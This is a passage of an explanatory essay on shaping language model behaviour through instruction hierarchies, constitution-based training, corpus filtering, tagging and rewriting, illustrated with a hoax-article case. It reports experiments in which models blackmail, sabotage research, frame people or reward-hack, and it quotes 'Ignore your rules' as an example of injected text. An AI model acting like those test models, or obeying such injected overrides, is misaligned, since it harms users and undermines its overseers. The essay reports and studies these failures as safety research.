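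$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some answer satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the system message requires a particular data format and the user asks for French, the model can satisfy both. If the user asks for a different format, the model should ignore the request. (Taken literally, the formula lets one impossible demand cancel everything else in the same message, so a sensible model has to apply it to each instruction separately.)

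The training tasks are deliberately easy apart from the conflict between messages. A high-ranked message might require the word "kiwi" in every answer, which a short program can check. An attacking model then writes a lower-ranked message, tries it on the model in training and revises it to make that model fail. Other tasks only look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. Refusing these tasks counts as a failure, so the model can't succeed by refusing everything.

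Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way with reinforcement learning:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness to people who adapt their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Robustness when system and developer messages conflict | 86% | 86% |
| Win rate against OpenAI's o1 in ordinary chat | 71% | 66% |

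The drop in unsafe behaviour needed both the policy in the prompt and the training that made the model follow it. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) varies the method by training models to reason about how the system and user instructions relate before they answer. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) varies it by using five levels of instructions, with rules from the model's provider at the top.

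Training a model to rank instructions by source doesn't teach it which claims to believe. The trained model should disregard "Ignore your rules" in a retrieved article because it is an instruction from a low-ranked source, but the ranking gives the model no reason to doubt a claim such as "Bakers use 450 °F." A developer could similarly train models on source reliability by rewarding answers that use the labels correctly, but the success of instruction ranking doesn't show that this would work.

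### Standing principles

Principles that should apply in every conversation, whether or not the application's developer includes them in the prompt, belong in training. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a document of such principles, *Claude's Constitution* (2026). According to the January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the document replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, meaning it should not undermine appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's stated reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

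Experimental evidence supports explaining the reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new transcripts with a system prompt that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and removed that prompt before training. This form of context distillation lowered the rate to about 3%.

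Conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice looked less like the test but worked even better. Three million tokens of them did as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, with a misalignment rate of about 1%, and the model also behaved better on a broader assessment. The most important step in producing the data was having Claude rewrite each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in its prompt. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

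Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, which reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories were clearly fictional and did not concern blackmail. Models can evidently learn how to behave from a text framed as fiction, which is useful here but would be harmful if the characters behaved badly. Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from chats with the same information, and the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

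These results come mostly from Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and its own tests. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect the method to stop a model from learning to reward-hack if its training rewards reward hacking. They also found that trained models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks and what they themselves think, so the models had not fully taken on the character in the documents.

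In their work, a system prompt that told the model to stop at nothing made bad behaviour more likely, but placing it before well-behaved answers during training reduced misalignment further. This is close to the reverse of inoculation, and it fits the surprise explanation of inoculation because good answers are less likely under such a prompt.

### Filtering, rewriting and tagging a corpus

A developer with false or harmful text in a corpus can remove it, rewrite it or keep it with a tag. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues compared tags with filtering in small models of 124 million weights. They scored each sentence or line automatically and placed a "good" or "bad" marker before it. When they started the trained model's text with the "good" marker, its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary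 pretraining. Tags also reduced leaks of personal information and violations of a Python style guide, though filtering reduced the style violations more.

These tags differ from the warnings on Slocum and colleagues' false documents. The corpus contained many examples under each tag, so the tag helped to predict what came next. The model also saw the "good" tag again at test time, which seems important. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) put quality labels from "low" to "high" before documents and raised the average score of a 7.5-billion-weight model from 43.1 to 48.7. In their tests of continued training on mathematics and code, most of the benefit disappeared when the test prompt had no label. The labels partly reflected factual accuracy, but the tests measured capability, not whether the model believed false documents.

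Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, added rewriting to the comparison. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights, gave them safety training, and then fine-tuned them on harmless mathematics problems, which can weaken such training. Finally, they measured how often harmful requests succeeded:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
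| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

The rewritten text kept the facts and explained the harm. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The complete method also inserted a warning tag at random positions in unsafe passages, and it lowered the rate to about 8%. A model trained on the tags only during fine-tuning had a rate of about 30%, but its pretraining was standard, so the rewritten text and other additions may account for part of the difference.

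Filtering had the opposite effect in a study of text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each and asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. They wrote synthetic documents about the scenarios in only one of the two sets of questions, and these documents made up about 1% of the training data for two of the models.

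| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, scenarios in the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The model trained on extra positive text chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model, even after both had the same post-training and were given a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Adding the text only in the last 10% of base training gave most of the benefit. The test used multiple-choice questions, so it is weaker evidence about what a model would do as an agent.

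The two filtering results may differ because the filtered text served different purposes. A model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, and text about harm may help it recognise one. Text about rogue AI instead gives the model examples of how an AI assistant behaves. This explanation is an inference, but other evidence also suggests that bad text can be useful. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), models pretrained on more toxic text produced more toxic output at first, but later training removed the toxicity more easily. Too much toxic text may reverse this advantage. Similarly, Tice and colleagues trained a model on extra text about badly behaved AI, and after post-training it was less misaligned than the ordinary model.

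The case for filtering is strongest when the aim is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about potentially dangerous biology from pretraining data. The resulting models resisted relearning the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, but they could still use the information when it was in their prompt. A developer who filters a corpus therefore still needs to control what the model retrieves.

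Developers can combine data filtering with later safety training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data from the corpus, followed by separate safety training.

### Flawed demonstrations and rewards

Sometimes the flawed examples are the only ones that teach a needed skill, or the developer can't tell which examples are flawed. Inoculation prompting is one option, though the unwanted behaviour can return under prompts similar to those used in training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tests another, in which each training example comes with feedback describing its flaw, and the prompt at test time asks for a response that would receive flawless feedback.

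Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on politically slanted writing, with each piece labeled by its slant, then tested with the label "UNBIASED". It was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels, so the improvement depended on the labels being correct. But before this fine-tuning, the model scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented a little under half of the damage. It is better to leave such data out if a developer can.

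In their other experiment, a model judged whether a user's sum was correct. It earned a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong sum and $s$ for accepting one, where $s$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and its level was labeled in the prompt. If $s$ is spread evenly over this range, accepting a wrong sum earns 1 on average, the same as rejecting it, so a model trained without the label has no incentive to correct the user. With the label, it can learn that rejecting wrong sums earns more when $s$ is low. At test time the label was set to zero, lower than any level in training. The model accepted wrong sums 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% without labels. Three of the nine training runs failed to reduce the problem, so a developer would have to test every run.

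### Studies that choose between context and weights

Two recent papers compare context and weights directly, but neither measures safety. Chlon and Huang break down the bits that each route saves on new data. On average,

$$\text{bits saved} = \text{information stored} + \text{prior repair} - \text{decoding loss}$$

Prior repair is the correction of general expectations, and decoding loss is what is lost when the stored information is used imperfectly. A context can store only what fits in its window, and a fine-tuned model only what its trainable weights can hold. Because of these limits, measuring one of the two is sometimes enough to choose between context and fine-tuning. When it isn't, a statistical test compares them on new queries. On GPT-2, the test identified the better option in 61,948 of 64,000 trials.

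Which route the method favours depends on the queries. If they are further hoax articles, it will favour whichever route makes hoaxes easier to predict. A developer who wants true answers would have to use questions with checked answers instead.

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, measured task success. Their agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, worked through 109 tasks such as repairing code and correcting database queries. It could keep earlier attempts in its prompt, learn from them through reinforcement learning, or do both. The best version of each approach had these success rates:

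| Where the agent kept its experience | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 28.8% |
| Weights only | 37.0% |
| Context only | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

The agents that relied on context looked up less information, which saved time, but they skipped useful checks. On the database tasks, they increasingly submitted an answer without running a query. Adding reinforcement learning restored many of the checks. These results are a reason to test whether an agent that reuses its experience still verifies its work, though the study doesn't show that either approach is safer.

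### Ten thousand hoax articles

Suppose a developer has 10,000 hoax articles, each with a fact-checker's warning, and wants a model that can discuss the hoaxes without treating them as true. One of the hoaxes is that professional bakers now bake cakes at 450 °F.

In **retrieval with labels**, the developer stores the articles and does not change the model's weights. Retrieval systems often split documents into passages, which can separate a warning at the top of an article from the claim. The developer should therefore attach the warning to every passage and retrieve the fact-checker's correction with it. The experiments on conflicting sources support including the correction, but it is an inference that the warnings will work on real hoaxes.

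Training on the labelled articles has the most direct evidence against it, because Slocum and colleagues found that warnings did little to prevent belief in plausible falsehoods. The risk depends on how many articles share a claim, since implanting a claim typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents. If the 10,000 articles cover five claims, each claim has about 2,000 articles, but if they cover 5,000 claims, each has about two. Two articles may do little harm, though nobody has tested warnings at that scale. Judging by the results of stratified inoculation, adding unlabelled examples with true answers should help.

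The developer could rewrite the false articles as accounts of the hoax. The cake article could become "Cakes usually bake at about 350 °F. A hoax claimed that professional bakers had switched to 450 °F." This text trains the model to predict the true temperature in an ordinary sentence, and the sentence with the false number also identifies it as a hoax. Maini and colleagues similarly asked for rewritten text in which each sentence was safe on its own. Their results support rewriting harmful text, but applying them to false claims is an inference. A denial alone may not be enough, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that their model partly ignored the difference between "is" and "is not". The developer should also add plain questions with true answers and check a sample of the rewrites for new errors.

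Leaving these articles out of the training data prevents the model from learning the hoaxes from them, but it may have encountered the hoaxes elsewhere, and they can still appear in a prompt. Automatic filters can also remove too much. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) found that most of the pages a harm filter wrongly flagged were reporting on harm. A hoax filter might likewise remove fact-checks, though this is also an inference.

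The developer should put the same questions to the original model first, to find out which hoaxes it already believes. Each option then needs a test with the frame and one without it:

| Option | Without the frame | With the frame | Additional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with labels | Passage without its label | Passage with its label | Two copies of the hoax and one correction |
| Training on labelled articles | Plain question | Question beneath the warning | Question beneath a similar or opposite warning |
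| Rewriting | Plain question | Question that mentions a hoax | Original article in the prompt |
| Leaving out | Plain question, then one with the article in the prompt | Article and warning in the prompt | Question about what the hoax claimed |

Questions asked without the warning matter most for the trained models, because users will rarely supply it. The tests should include practical tasks, such as writing a recipe, as well as direct questions about the claim. If the developer tests 300 randomly chosen hoaxes and the model repeats none of them, the true rate at which it repeats hoaxes is probably below 1%.

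A sensible plan is to keep the original articles out of training, store them for retrieval with their labels and corrections, and train on the rewritten accounts only if the model has to discuss the hoaxes without retrieval. No experiment has tested this combination. If the model treats more hoaxes as true after training on the rewritten accounts, the developer should discard the newly trained version and rely on retrieval.
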